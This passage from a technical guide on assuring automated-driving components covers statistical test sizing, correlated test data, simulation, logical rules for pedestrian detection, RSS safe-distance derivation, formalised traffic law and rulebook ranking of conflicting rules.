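Suppose a component fails on a share *p* of samples, independently of one another. The chance that it gets *n* samples right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that a component exactly at the limit has at most a small chance α of passing by luck. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. A recall of 0.910 allows a miss probability of *p* = 0.09, so *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.91) = 31.8, and the test needs 32 markings without a miss. For a rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so the test must run for about 3/λ hours without a failure. The table applies these calculations to three limits from the York lane-centring case.

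| Failures in the test | Recall above 0.910 | Precision above 0.995 | Below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 markings | 598 detections | 3.0 × 10⁸ hours |
| 1 | 51 markings | 947 detections | 4.7 × 10⁸ hours |
| 2 | 68 markings | 1,258 detections | 6.3 × 10⁸ hours |

A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete 3 × 10⁸ hours.

The rows with failures use the binomial distribution for the samples and the Poisson distribution for the hours. Permitting failures makes the test longer, but lets a component pass despite them. The team has to choose the number of permitted failures before the test starts. If it instead extends the test after each failure until the results match a row in the table, a bad component's chance of passing rises above 5%.

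The shortest test is seldom the best because it often fails detectors that are good enough. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 is well above the limit, but it would find 32 out of 32 markings only 19% of the time. In a test with 350 markings and up to 22 permitted misses, the same detector would pass about 90% of the time, while a detector at the limit would still pass less than 5% of the time.

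### Lowering a measured recall

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) tested a traffic-sign network on 480 images of construction-site signs. The network recognised 470, a recall of 98%. To allow for the sample size, they suggest assuming a recall of 95.6%, the lower end of what they call a 95% interval. But their range fits a 99% interval, and a 95% interval would start at about 96.2%.

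They then lower the figure to 94% because the network's confidence scores are imperfectly calibrated. Gaps in the data lower it further, to 91% if the data cover 99% of the listed combinations of conditions and to 70% if they cover 90%. These later steps use Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Weak supporting evidence moves weight from belief and disbelief to uncertainty. At 90% coverage, the 480 signs count as only about 17.

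There is no evidence that this is the right discount. The network still recognised 470 signs, even if it is poorly calibrated, and Herd and Burton say that researchers still need to check how well the results capture the real statistical uncertainty. The limit based on sample size can serve as a pass criterion, but the further discounts are better used to decide where to collect more evidence. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) have since used the same logic to judge how well measured values support a safety requirement.

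### Frames from the same drive

The formula for *n* assumes independent samples, which successive frames are not, as in the lane-centring case. A common correction is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per sequence, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same sequence. With 10,000 frames in sequences of 100 and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 10,000/(1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 111. If no frame fails, a team can only claim an error rate below 2.7%, rather than the 0.03% it would claim if it counted all 10,000 frames as separate samples.

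Longer recordings add little evidence because, at a correlation of 0.9 between frames, a sequence never counts for more than 1/0.9 = 1.11 independent samples, however many frames it has. Showing a precision of 0.995 takes 598 independent samples, so the team would need about 540 sequences of 100 frames, even though six sequences contain that many frames.

The team cannot estimate ρ from a test without errors, so it should count each sequence as one sample. Even this count may overstate the evidence if several sequences come from the same street or storm.

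### Using a test set repeatedly

Suppose developers test 20 versions of a model, all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version passes. Results on a shared test set are usually related, which lowers this chance, but it is still likely to be well above 5%.

Dividing α by the number of attempts keeps the total risk at 5%. For 20 attempts, α becomes 0.0025, and the precision limit requires 1,196 detections instead of 598. This correction works only if developers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data. A team can keep one dataset for everyday testing and another, which developers cannot access, for the release decision.

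### Large samples from the wrong conditions

A confidence level accounts only for random sampling error, not for unrepresentative test data. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and 30% of encounters happen at night. Its overall miss rate is 3.35%. A test on a million daytime images would give a very precise estimate of 0.5%, about one-seventh of the true rate.

A test sample can also include every condition but have too few examples of the rare ones to show much about them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a detector on public driving images with 24,650 labelled people. The detector found 65% of them, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The paper's method estimates the detection rate separately for each situation, adding one success and one failure to the counts, which gives 6/24, or 25%, for those 22 people.

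They place these scenes among those where recall seems adequate but uncertain and the team should therefore test more. That overrates the detector. If the 22 people are independent samples, the true recall is very probably below 45%, so the weakness is already clear. But the samples may not be independent, because several of the people could appear in the same image.

Separate estimates also depend on correct weather tags. The images of clear days contain 4,242 people. If 1% of them were mistakenly tagged as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for the foggy scenes would rise from 25% to 51%.

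### Arguing from a test result to a safety claim

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, separate what a test measures from what the team wants to claim. The claim is

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) > contract performance

The claim is that for an input *i* that meets the assumptions A, the model M satisfies its guarantees G with more than the required probability. The test only shows that a measurement on a finite sample exceeds a target, so the team must argue that reaching this target implies the claim.

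Six points in their assurance argument need such support. Two concern the assumptions about the operating conditions and the performance limits given to the model. The others concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results. For the last two, the team must defend four claims, and an ordinary test set supports each imperfectly.

| Claim | Weakness of an ordinary test set |
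|---|---|
| The samples can reveal faults | A good overall result can hide a systematic fault, such as too much reliance on people's legs |
| The samples represent the input domain | They may share the training data's biases and contain few rare cases |
| The measurement reflects real performance | The camera and surroundings may differ from those in the vehicle |
| The result extends to untested inputs | The size and distribution of the data limit what the team can claim |

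To illustrate the first weakness, Burton and colleagues hid the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. They looked at ten feature maps (sets of activations inside the network) that normally responded to lower bodies. The maps' activation rates fell from 80–85% to 5–25%. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on visible lower bodies.

The drop is unsurprising, because they had chosen these maps for their response to lower bodies. They do not report how many more pedestrians the network missed, so a team would still need a recall test on people whose legs are hidden, for example behind parked cars. Burton and colleagues conclude that every evaluation technique has constraints and assumptions, and they recommend combining several.

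### Combining evidence from components

No sampling rule makes 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving feasible, so teams have to replace some of the driving with assumptions. Werling and colleagues do this by measuring the components separately and calculating how often the whole system fails.

In their example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The estimate for each sensor is

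estimated failure probability = (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2)

The added numbers come from treating every failure probability as equally likely before the test. The three estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. (A later example in the paper prints them ten times too small.) If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

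To reach this estimate by testing only the complete system, the team would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times as much data.

The saving depends on independence, which 1,000 encounters can't confirm. If two sensors failed together in one encounter in 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often as estimated, but a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no joint failure. Werling and colleagues address this problem by modeling shared causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a probability distribution for each. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two distances separately could understate the risk. The network can only include shared causes that somebody has identified.

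Their estimates are also averages, not confidence limits. They calculate a failure rate as (failures + 1)/hours, so 2,000 hours without a failure give 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The data give only 63% confidence that the true rate is below that figure, and the 95% limit is about three times as high. An average works for calculating expected risk, but a team that has promised 95% confidence needs the higher value.

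### Simulation

The BMW framework then uses simulation to estimate the risk of each hazardous scenario. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with invented values for a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane.

Engineers first find out which conditions affect the detection distance. In the example, they vary one condition at a time over 100 test drives and find that the other vehicle's sideways position and the car's own speed affect it. In a second plan, they test all 16 combinations of high and low values for four conditions, six times each. From these 96 drives, they find that the other vehicle's angle also has an effect. They missed this under the first plan because they varied the angle only at low speed, where it made no difference.

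Engineers then fit probability distributions to the conditions and sensor errors, and use a computer to draw 100,000 random cases. The estimated injury probability is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a margin of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, about ten times the risk budget for the entire system. Further analysis shows that the car's speed has the largest effect on the risk, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane.

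The margin covers only the randomness of the simulation. Ten million cases would make it ten times smaller, but the result would still be wrong if the simulated sensors worked better in rain than real ones do. The result depends on the model resembling the real car and road. Engineers can partly test whether it does by repeating selected simulated cases with the real vehicle, as Werling and colleagues suggest.

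### Extrapolating from large errors

Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the largest errors in a test and extend it to errors that nobody has observed. Suppose a lane position is wrong by more than 0.30 m once an hour, and errors become ten times rarer with every further 0.05 m. Errors above 0.66 m would then occur about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If errors became ten times rarer with every further 0.06 m instead, the rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, 16 times as high.

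A small error in the curve therefore has a large effect on the result. The method also assumes that very large errors arise in the same way as moderate ones. A detector might usually be off by a few centimetres because of camera noise, but occasionally by a metre because it follows a strip of tar. Data on the smaller errors could not be used to predict the errors caused by tar.

### Releasing in stages

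A manufacturer can release a function on a few roads or at low speeds, then allow it on more roads or at higher speeds as evidence accumulates. Suppose 10,000 cars each use the function for an hour a day. A year without failures gives 3.65 million hours, which supports a failure rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 82 years without failures. A staged release can therefore expose a component that is much worse than expected, but it can't quickly confirm a very low failure rate.

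This approach assumes that monitoring detects the failures and that the next stage resembles the previous one. It also exposes people to a risk that the manufacturer has not fully measured. Shadow mode avoids this risk by running the model in the car without letting it control the car. But recordings made this way do not show how other drivers would have reacted to the model's decisions.

Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that examines every emergency manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster in one region or on one stretch of road, criteria set in advance determine when to switch the function off there.

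In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd and colleagues also use data from the road to update confidence in an assurance argument, but they acknowledge that their method gives old and new evidence equal weight. Suppose a detector has missed 0.1% of objects in a million encounters, then misses 5% in the next 10,000 because of a new type of road sign. The overall estimate rises only to 0.15%. A monitoring requirement should therefore also specify how many failures within a recent period, such as the last 30 days, trigger a review.

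## Turning domain knowledge into requirements on perception

No test set contains every pedestrian, but engineers know some things that hold for nearly all of them. A head belongs to a person, people do not float, and the color of a person's coat does not change whether they are a pedestrian. These rules also apply to images that nobody has recorded, so they can supplement test evidence.

### A partial specification of "pedestrian"

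Any definition of "pedestrian" is likely to leave someone out, as in the wheelchair example above. Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, still proposes extracting a generally accepted description and using it to find gaps in the data and the model. If the description includes people with walking frames and the data set has none, the team has found a missing requirement on the data.

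Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, suggest listing the pedestrian's pose, extent, movement and activity, and conditions that affect detection, such as lighting, occlusion and clothing. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adds the required distance and the number of consecutive errors the system can tolerate.

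A partial specification is a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish sufficient conditions, which identify objects that are almost certainly pedestrians, from necessary conditions, which rule objects out. Their 8-foot height limit is a necessary condition, so a tester can use it to reject a "pedestrian" as tall as a lamp post without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

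Context and statistics can also inform requirements. For example, a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. Comparing a data set with the known distribution of pedestrian heights can reveal that it contains hardly any children, although the distribution cannot show that a single detection is wrong.

ISO 26262 already lists plausibility checks among its methods for detecting software errors. Salay and Czarnecki point out that, for a learned component, these checks can only cover what the partial specification covers.

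### From a known fact to a requirement

Schwalbe and Schels propose a procedure for turning such knowledge into rules. For the rule that a head belongs to a person, it could work as follows:

1. Choose the concepts, here "head" and "person". The vocabulary of a program that generates synthetic scenes is a good source.
2. Define the relation. In an image, "belongs to" might mean that the head lies inside the person's box.
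3. Write the rule: wherever there is a head, there is a person.
4. Decide where to apply it. The team can use the rule to check labels, train the network, test it or check its outputs while driving.
5. Measure how often the network breaks the rule, and retrain it if necessary. Schwalbe and Schels favour adding counterexamples and a penalty for violations.

A pedestrian detector usually detects people but not their heads. A small concept detector attached to the network's activations, as described above, can provide a score for heads.

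The table sorts rules into four types, with possible requirements and exceptions.

| Type | Known fact | Possible requirement | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | People do not float | The lower edge of a pedestrian's box shall touch the ground | A worker on a lifting platform |
| Hierarchical | A head belongs to a person | Every detected head shall lie inside a detected person | A mannequin's head |
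| Temporal | Objects do not vanish between frames | If the detector finds a pedestrian in five successive frames, it shall find them in the sixth | The pedestrian walks behind a van |
| Invariance | Clothing colour does not affect whether someone is a pedestrian | Recolouring a coat in a test image shall not remove the detection | Dark clothing at night, which can hide the person from the camera |

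Rules about classes can also exclude combinations. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the examples that a motorbike cannot be a bus and a traffic light cannot turn left.

None of these rules is enough alone. A false obstacle that stays in the lane for ten seconds satisfies the temporal rule, and a detector that never finds anyone satisfies the invariance rule.

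### Scoring one rule in fuzzy logic

Suppose the network gives a head a score of 0.9 and the person around it a score of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, ordinary logic treats the head as present and the person as absent, so the output breaks the rule. The output would also break the rule if the person's score were 0.49, but would satisfy it at 0.51, although the two scores are nearly the same.

Fuzzy logic avoids this jump by treating scores between 0 and 1 as degrees of truth. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, compare several versions. In the Łukasiewicz version, the truth value of "head implies person" is

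min(1, 1 − head + person) = min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.4

When the head scores 0.9 and the person 0.3, the truth value is 0.4 and the violation is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the amount by which the head's score exceeds the person's. If the person has the higher score, the violation is zero. Another version of the formula multiplies the scores and gives a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so a requirement with a numerical limit must specify which version it uses. The scores should also be calibrated, because otherwise a score of 0.9 may correspond to different probabilities for a head and a person.

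A team can use the violation in three ways.

| Use | What happens with the 0.6 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Test metric | Testers average the violations, or count those above a limit | None beyond the tested images |
| Training penalty | Training adds a multiple of 0.6 to the error it tries to reduce | None; the trained network may still break the rule |
| Check while driving | Software raises an alarm or changes the output | An alarm for every violation above the limit, or a corrected output that obeys the rule but may be wrong |

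Checking the rule does not reveal when the network misses the whole person. With scores of 0.1 for the head and 0.05 for the person, the rule's truth value is still 0.95. Lowering the head's score by 0.1 also reduces the training penalty as much as raising the person's score by 0.1, so the network could learn to satisfy the rule by detecting fewer heads. To prevent this, the team can keep the head detector fixed during training and measure its recall separately.

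Schwalbe and colleagues tested a similar rule on everyday photographs, using eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles instead of heads. They looked for images in which a detector had missed a sizeable part of a person. For the smaller of their two detectors, one alarm setting found at least 98% of these images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. But the paper's other scores suggest that about 58% of the images contained such an error, so an alarm on every image would have done almost as well. A stricter setting was more informative because at least 95% of its alarms were correct, although it might find only one faulty image in ten.

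Fuzzy logic itself contributed little once the alarm threshold was tuned. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.755 with fuzzy logic and 0.749 with ordinary logic. The gap was much larger at the default threshold of 0.5, where fuzzy logic scored 0.592 and ordinary logic 0.421, so fuzzy scoring mainly helps a team that lacks the data to tune a threshold.

The rule also helped reveal patterns in the errors. Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the worst violations and found that the smaller detector missed people whose faces were slightly covered. The larger one seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. A team can turn findings like these into data requirements.

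### Rule violations in driving videos

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian et al., 2022) adds 243 logical rules to a data set of 22 driving videos. Each bounding box in the videos can have several of 41 labels for road users, traffic lights, actions and locations. Of the rules, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Others link actions to road users, for example by requiring anything that is crossing to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The rules reduce the number of possible label combinations from about 2.2 trillion to about 5 million.

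Six video models trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. This figure probably overstates how often the predictions were contradictory. Two of the rules require every box to have a road user or traffic light, and every road user to have a location. A box with no confident label breaks both, and the models broke about two rules per prediction, so many violations may come from such boxes. But all six models also labelled some traffic lights as red and green at once.

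Giunchiglia and colleagues then enforced the rules by penalizing violations during training, correcting the output, or both. The table shows the mean average precision, out of 100, of the model that scored best overall.

| Version | Mean average precision | Always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 30.78 | No |
| Training penalty | 31.78 | No |
| Correction that changes as few labels as possible | 30.56 | Yes |
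| Correction that prefers to change unreliable labels | 30.78 | Yes |
| Training penalty and the second correction | 31.81 | Yes |

Almost all the improvement came from the training penalty, which hardly reduced the number of violations. The corrections ensured compliance but barely improved accuracy, and changing as few labels as possible made all six models slightly worse. The one-point gain is also uncertain, because Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best of several settings for each version. With the same type of penalty, another model's score fell from 28.79 to 28.47.

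### Neuro-symbolic results from 2025 and 2026

Neuro-symbolic methods combine neural networks with logical rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes two such approaches for perception. Energy-based models score how well a prediction fits the rules, while a detector called MOD-CL gives each bounding box several labels and uses a constrained loss to make the labels consistent.

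*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the rules into the output layer, which gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose a network assigns a traffic light probabilities of 0.3 for red only, 0.2 for green only, 0.4 for both and 0.1 for neither. If the rules forbid red and green together, the layer divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.6, which gives 0.5 for red only, 0.33 for green only and 0.17 for neither.

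Language models also wrote the rules from plain descriptions, which could save experts much work. On the ROAD-R data, the predictor reached an F1 score of 0.31 with the experts' rules and 0.22 with rules from the best of three language models. The other two models produced no usable result. All three were open-weight models, so the results do not show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

The rules that the best model generated for ROAD-R permitted 1.03 times as many label combinations as the experts' rules, but excluded some valid combinations and permitted some invalid ones. A team therefore cannot verify generated rules by comparing the number of permitted combinations.

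Translating a sentence into logic can also introduce errors. Bortolotti and colleagues' introductory example states that a car can move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Their formula requires the car to move forward under those conditions, so it rules out a car that waits. Someone who knows the traffic situation should review every rule, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

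### Rules that are only usually true

A rule is most harmful when it is nearly always true and the software uses it to delete detections. Suppose a detector finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians, and a filter based on the rule that pedestrians stand on the ground removes any who appear to float. If it removes 5 of the 980, the number of missed pedestrians rises from 20 to 25. Some of those five might be standing behind parked cars that hide their feet, and they could step into the road.

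Bortolotti and colleagues point out that if a strictly enforced rule excludes a valid case, the network can never predict that case. In one of their tasks outside driving, a generated rule set permitted only 2% of the valid combinations, and the F1 score fell by 0.11. In another, the rule set permitted 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have, but the score fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Rules that are too loose may therefore do less harm than rules that are too strict, at least on data similar to the training data.

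Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings, because people do not always obey it. Strictly enforcing it could have suppressed the correct label for someone crossing elsewhere. They kept only rules that every label in the data satisfied. This is a sensible first check, but 22 videos cannot contain every exception. The rule that only pedestrians and cyclists cross would no longer hold if the system also had to detect deer.

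The same check can also lead a team to discard a good rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that an object cannot move towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect labels violated it. A team should instead examine each violation in its labelled data, then correct the label or add an exception to the rule. If 3,000 independent, representative pedestrians include no exception, the team can claim with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of pedestrians are exceptions.

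An exception only helps if the system can recognise it. "Unless the person is on a ladder" is useless if the camera software often misses ladders. The team should therefore also limit what the software may do after a violation. A requirement for the floating rule could read:

"If the lower edge of a pedestrian's box is visible and more than 0.3 m above the ground, the component shall mark the detection as implausible, unless it also detects a ladder, platform or vehicle supporting the person. It shall not delete the detection or lower its score. A second sensor shall check any marked detection in or near the vehicle's path."

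The 0.3 m is an example, and the team would have to derive the actual value from the errors in its distance measurements. The rule does not apply if the feet are hidden. If the software misses the ladder, the detection is still kept.

Salay and Czarnecki also use a necessary condition cautiously. When their example network is unsure whether an object is a pedestrian, a simple program treats it as one if it is less than 8 feet tall, so the car plans for unpredictable movement. They consider it unrealistic to treat every object as a pedestrian, since a car that did this with bins and bollards would hardly be usable.

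### Fewer contradictions or fewer hazardous errors

None of these studies shows that obeying rules reduces hazardous errors. The ROAD-R experiments measure average precision and Bortolotti and colleagues measure F1 scores, but neither metric reflects how dangerous an error is. Schwalbe and colleagues come closest, because they compare rule violations with missed people, but they used everyday photographs and did not consider whether a car could have hit anyone.

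A correction can make an error more dangerous. If a light is red and the network reports both red and green, the rest of the system can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong. If the correction removes "red", the output satisfies the rule but could send the car into the junction. The component should therefore pass on a warning with every corrected output and store the original for engineers to examine.

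A team could test whether a rule improves safety by running the same detector with and without it on recorded drives. The team should count missed pedestrians in the car's path and false obstacles that would cause braking, and report known exceptions to the rule separately. Suppose the rule prevents 40 false obstacles but adds 3 missed pedestrians. The detector's precision may improve, but the team would still have to show that the additional misses fit within the risk accepted for the vehicle.

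## Writing requirements for learned planners

A planner takes the positions and speeds of surrounding road users and returns a trajectory, a list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. Limits on recall and precision do not transfer to a learned planner, because there is no single correct trajectory to compare its output with. For example, a driver behind a slow lorry may be driving safely whether they overtake or wait.

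A planner's errors change the situations it faces next. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a recorded video, the next frame is unchanged. If a planner steers 20 cm too far left, its next decision starts 20 cm further left, and the driver alongside may already have reacted. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that engineers can use recorded data to validate perception but not planning.

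Requirements are in one respect easier to write for planners than for detectors. Physics and traffic law already define much of what counts as acceptable driving, whereas nobody can fully define a pedestrian.

### Deriving a safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned part of this knowledge into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it.

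The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a minimum gap. The derivation assumes the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone should expect. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, accelerates during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The gap must cover the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

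Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time, b_min is the minimum braking it applies afterwards, and b_max is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. If the result is negative, d_min is zero. The table shows the calculation for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

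| Part of the stopping distance | Term | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at its original speed while it reacts | v_r·ρ | 30.00 m |
| Extra travel because it accelerates | ½·a·ρ² | 1.50 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 33 m/s | (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) | 136.13 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | v_f² / (2·b_max) | −56.25 m |
| Safe distance | d_min | 111.38 m |

The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop, so the proof must also show that they cannot touch earlier. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the rear car is faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this is useful because software can check a condition now, from current speeds and positions, that guarantees safety later. He also warns that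 such proofs can contain mistakes when people write them on paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since proved the rule for following another car with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the logic.

RSS limits how the car responds when the gap is too small, which suggests this wording: "If the gap to the car ahead falls below d_min, the planner shall accelerate by no more than 3 m/s² for at most 1 s, then brake by at least 4 m/s² until the gap is safe or the car has stopped." A tester can check this on any trajectory, whatever network produced it. Requiring the gap always to exceed d_min would be wrong, because the planner would violate it whenever another car cut in.

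### Choosing the assumed values

The distance depends heavily on the four assumed values. Each row below changes the worked example only as stated.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 111 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 83 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 86 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 66 m |
| Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 123 m |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 168 m |
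| Hasuo's example values: 0.3 s, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² | 70 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a choice between soundness and usefulness. If a team assumes that the car ahead can brake harder, the proof covers more cases, but the car obstructs traffic more. They propose that regulators set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Unlike the other values, the rear car's own are ones the manufacturer has to guarantee. Assuming that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 45 m, but it also places requirements on the tyres, the brakes and whichever component detects a slippery road.

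The standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), covers assumptions about other road users. For each of a set of common scenarios, it lists the quantities that developers must bound. For following another vehicle, the quantity is that vehicle's braking. For a pedestrian at a crossing, the quantities include walking speed, how fast the pedestrian can change direction, and response time. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which an overview by IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The overview gives the bounds as symbols without numbers, and the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for a scenario.

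Developers therefore still have to choose the numbers, and the choice can decide whether the car is usable. The working group's review of 30 documents found average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing away from a crossing, and one value of 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of a world-record sprinter. If a pedestrian 3 m from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, they reach the path in 2 s, and the car covers 28 m in that time. If the pedestrian moves at 4.6 m/s, the car covers only 9 m before they reach the path, and if they move at 12.4 m/s, about 3 m. A car designed to allow for the highest speed would have to drive very slowly past any pavement with people on it.

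Regulators had fixed only two such values when the working group presented its overview in January 2022. German rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at up to 10 m/s², and this assumption gives the 123 m in the table. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so the 4 m/s² in the worked example still counts as ordinary driving. IEEE has added a companion document, IEEE 3321, on how to find and justify values. In May 2026, IEEE was selling the approved draft of an amendment that adds scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026).

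### From traffic law to a formula

German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. *SanDRA* (2025), which concerns driving decisions made by a large language model, formalizes this rule. Its distance formula has the same structure as the RSS formula but leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the values of the worked example, the *SanDRA* formula gives 86 m and RSS gives 111 m. Because the results differ by 25 m, a requirement to "keep the legal distance" is ambiguous unless it specifies a formula.

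Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe a procedure for German motorways. They split each rule into a premise, which determines when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. They then search the law for exceptions and add the opposite of each exception to the premise. Finally, they define every term so that a computer can evaluate it. The ban on overtaking on the right, with two of its exceptions, becomes

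always ( not dense traffic AND not in an acceleration lane → do not pass on the right )

The word "always" comes from temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "next", "until" and "eventually". A program can evaluate the formula at each moment of a recorded or simulated drive.

Defining the terms takes more judgement than writing the formula. The law does not define overtaking, but courts have ruled that passing a vehicle is enough. The law also requires the overtaking vehicle's speed to be "substantially higher", which courts have interpreted as 10 km/h faster for lorries. Esterle and colleagues had no figure for cars, so they used the one for lorries. They found no usable value for dense traffic, so they defined it as a minimum number of vehicles within a certain radius. A team has to record such choices as assumptions, because changing the radius could change whether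 a planner passes a test.

Some rules also conflict. Traffic already on a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues found that the law does not make merging in turn an exception to right of way. No planner can satisfy both rules in every merge, so the team has to decide before testing which one applies.

Language models can do part of the translation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* lists TR2MTL, a framework that uses a language model to turn traffic rules into temporal logic. A traffic lawyer should check the result, just as an expert should check generated perception rules.

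### Ranking rules that conflict

If a cyclist swerves into the lane too close for the car to stop, the car can either brake in its lane and hit the cyclist at 5 m/s or cross a solid line into the empty opposite lane for 2 s. A planner that treats the rules against hitting cyclists and crossing solid lines as absolute has no permitted trajectory.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such cases. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, can multiply the time above the limit by the largest excess. The rules are ranked, and the planner uses a lower rule only to choose between trajectories that score equally on the higher ones. In the cyclist example, the collision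 rule ranks first. Crossing the line scores 0 on that rule and staying in the lane scores 5, so the car crosses the line.

A weighted sum could give the opposite answer. With a weight of 1 for each m/s of impact speed and 3 for each second across the line, hitting the cyclist has a penalty of 5 and crossing the line has a penalty of 6. Ranking prevents minor violations from adding up to more than a collision, but it also lets the smallest improvement on a higher rule justify any violation of a lower one. If keeping clear of obstacles ranked above lane keeping and had no threshold, the car would cross a solid line to pass a parked van with one more centimetre of space.

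Teams can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In one example, Censi and colleagues leave lane keeping and clearance from obstacles unranked, so the planner may prioritize either one. A tester then cannot fail the planner for either choice, so the team should rank every pair whose order affects safety.

In a more questionable example, the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause. A car that must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle therefore hits the obstacle. This is sensible if the obstacle is a fallen box, but a pedestrian who steps out illegally can be killed as easily as one on a crossing. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by the severity of the injury, regardless of who is to blame. A safety requirement should therefore rank harm to people first and use fault only to choose between outcomes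 with similar harm.

### Proving a property of a highway network

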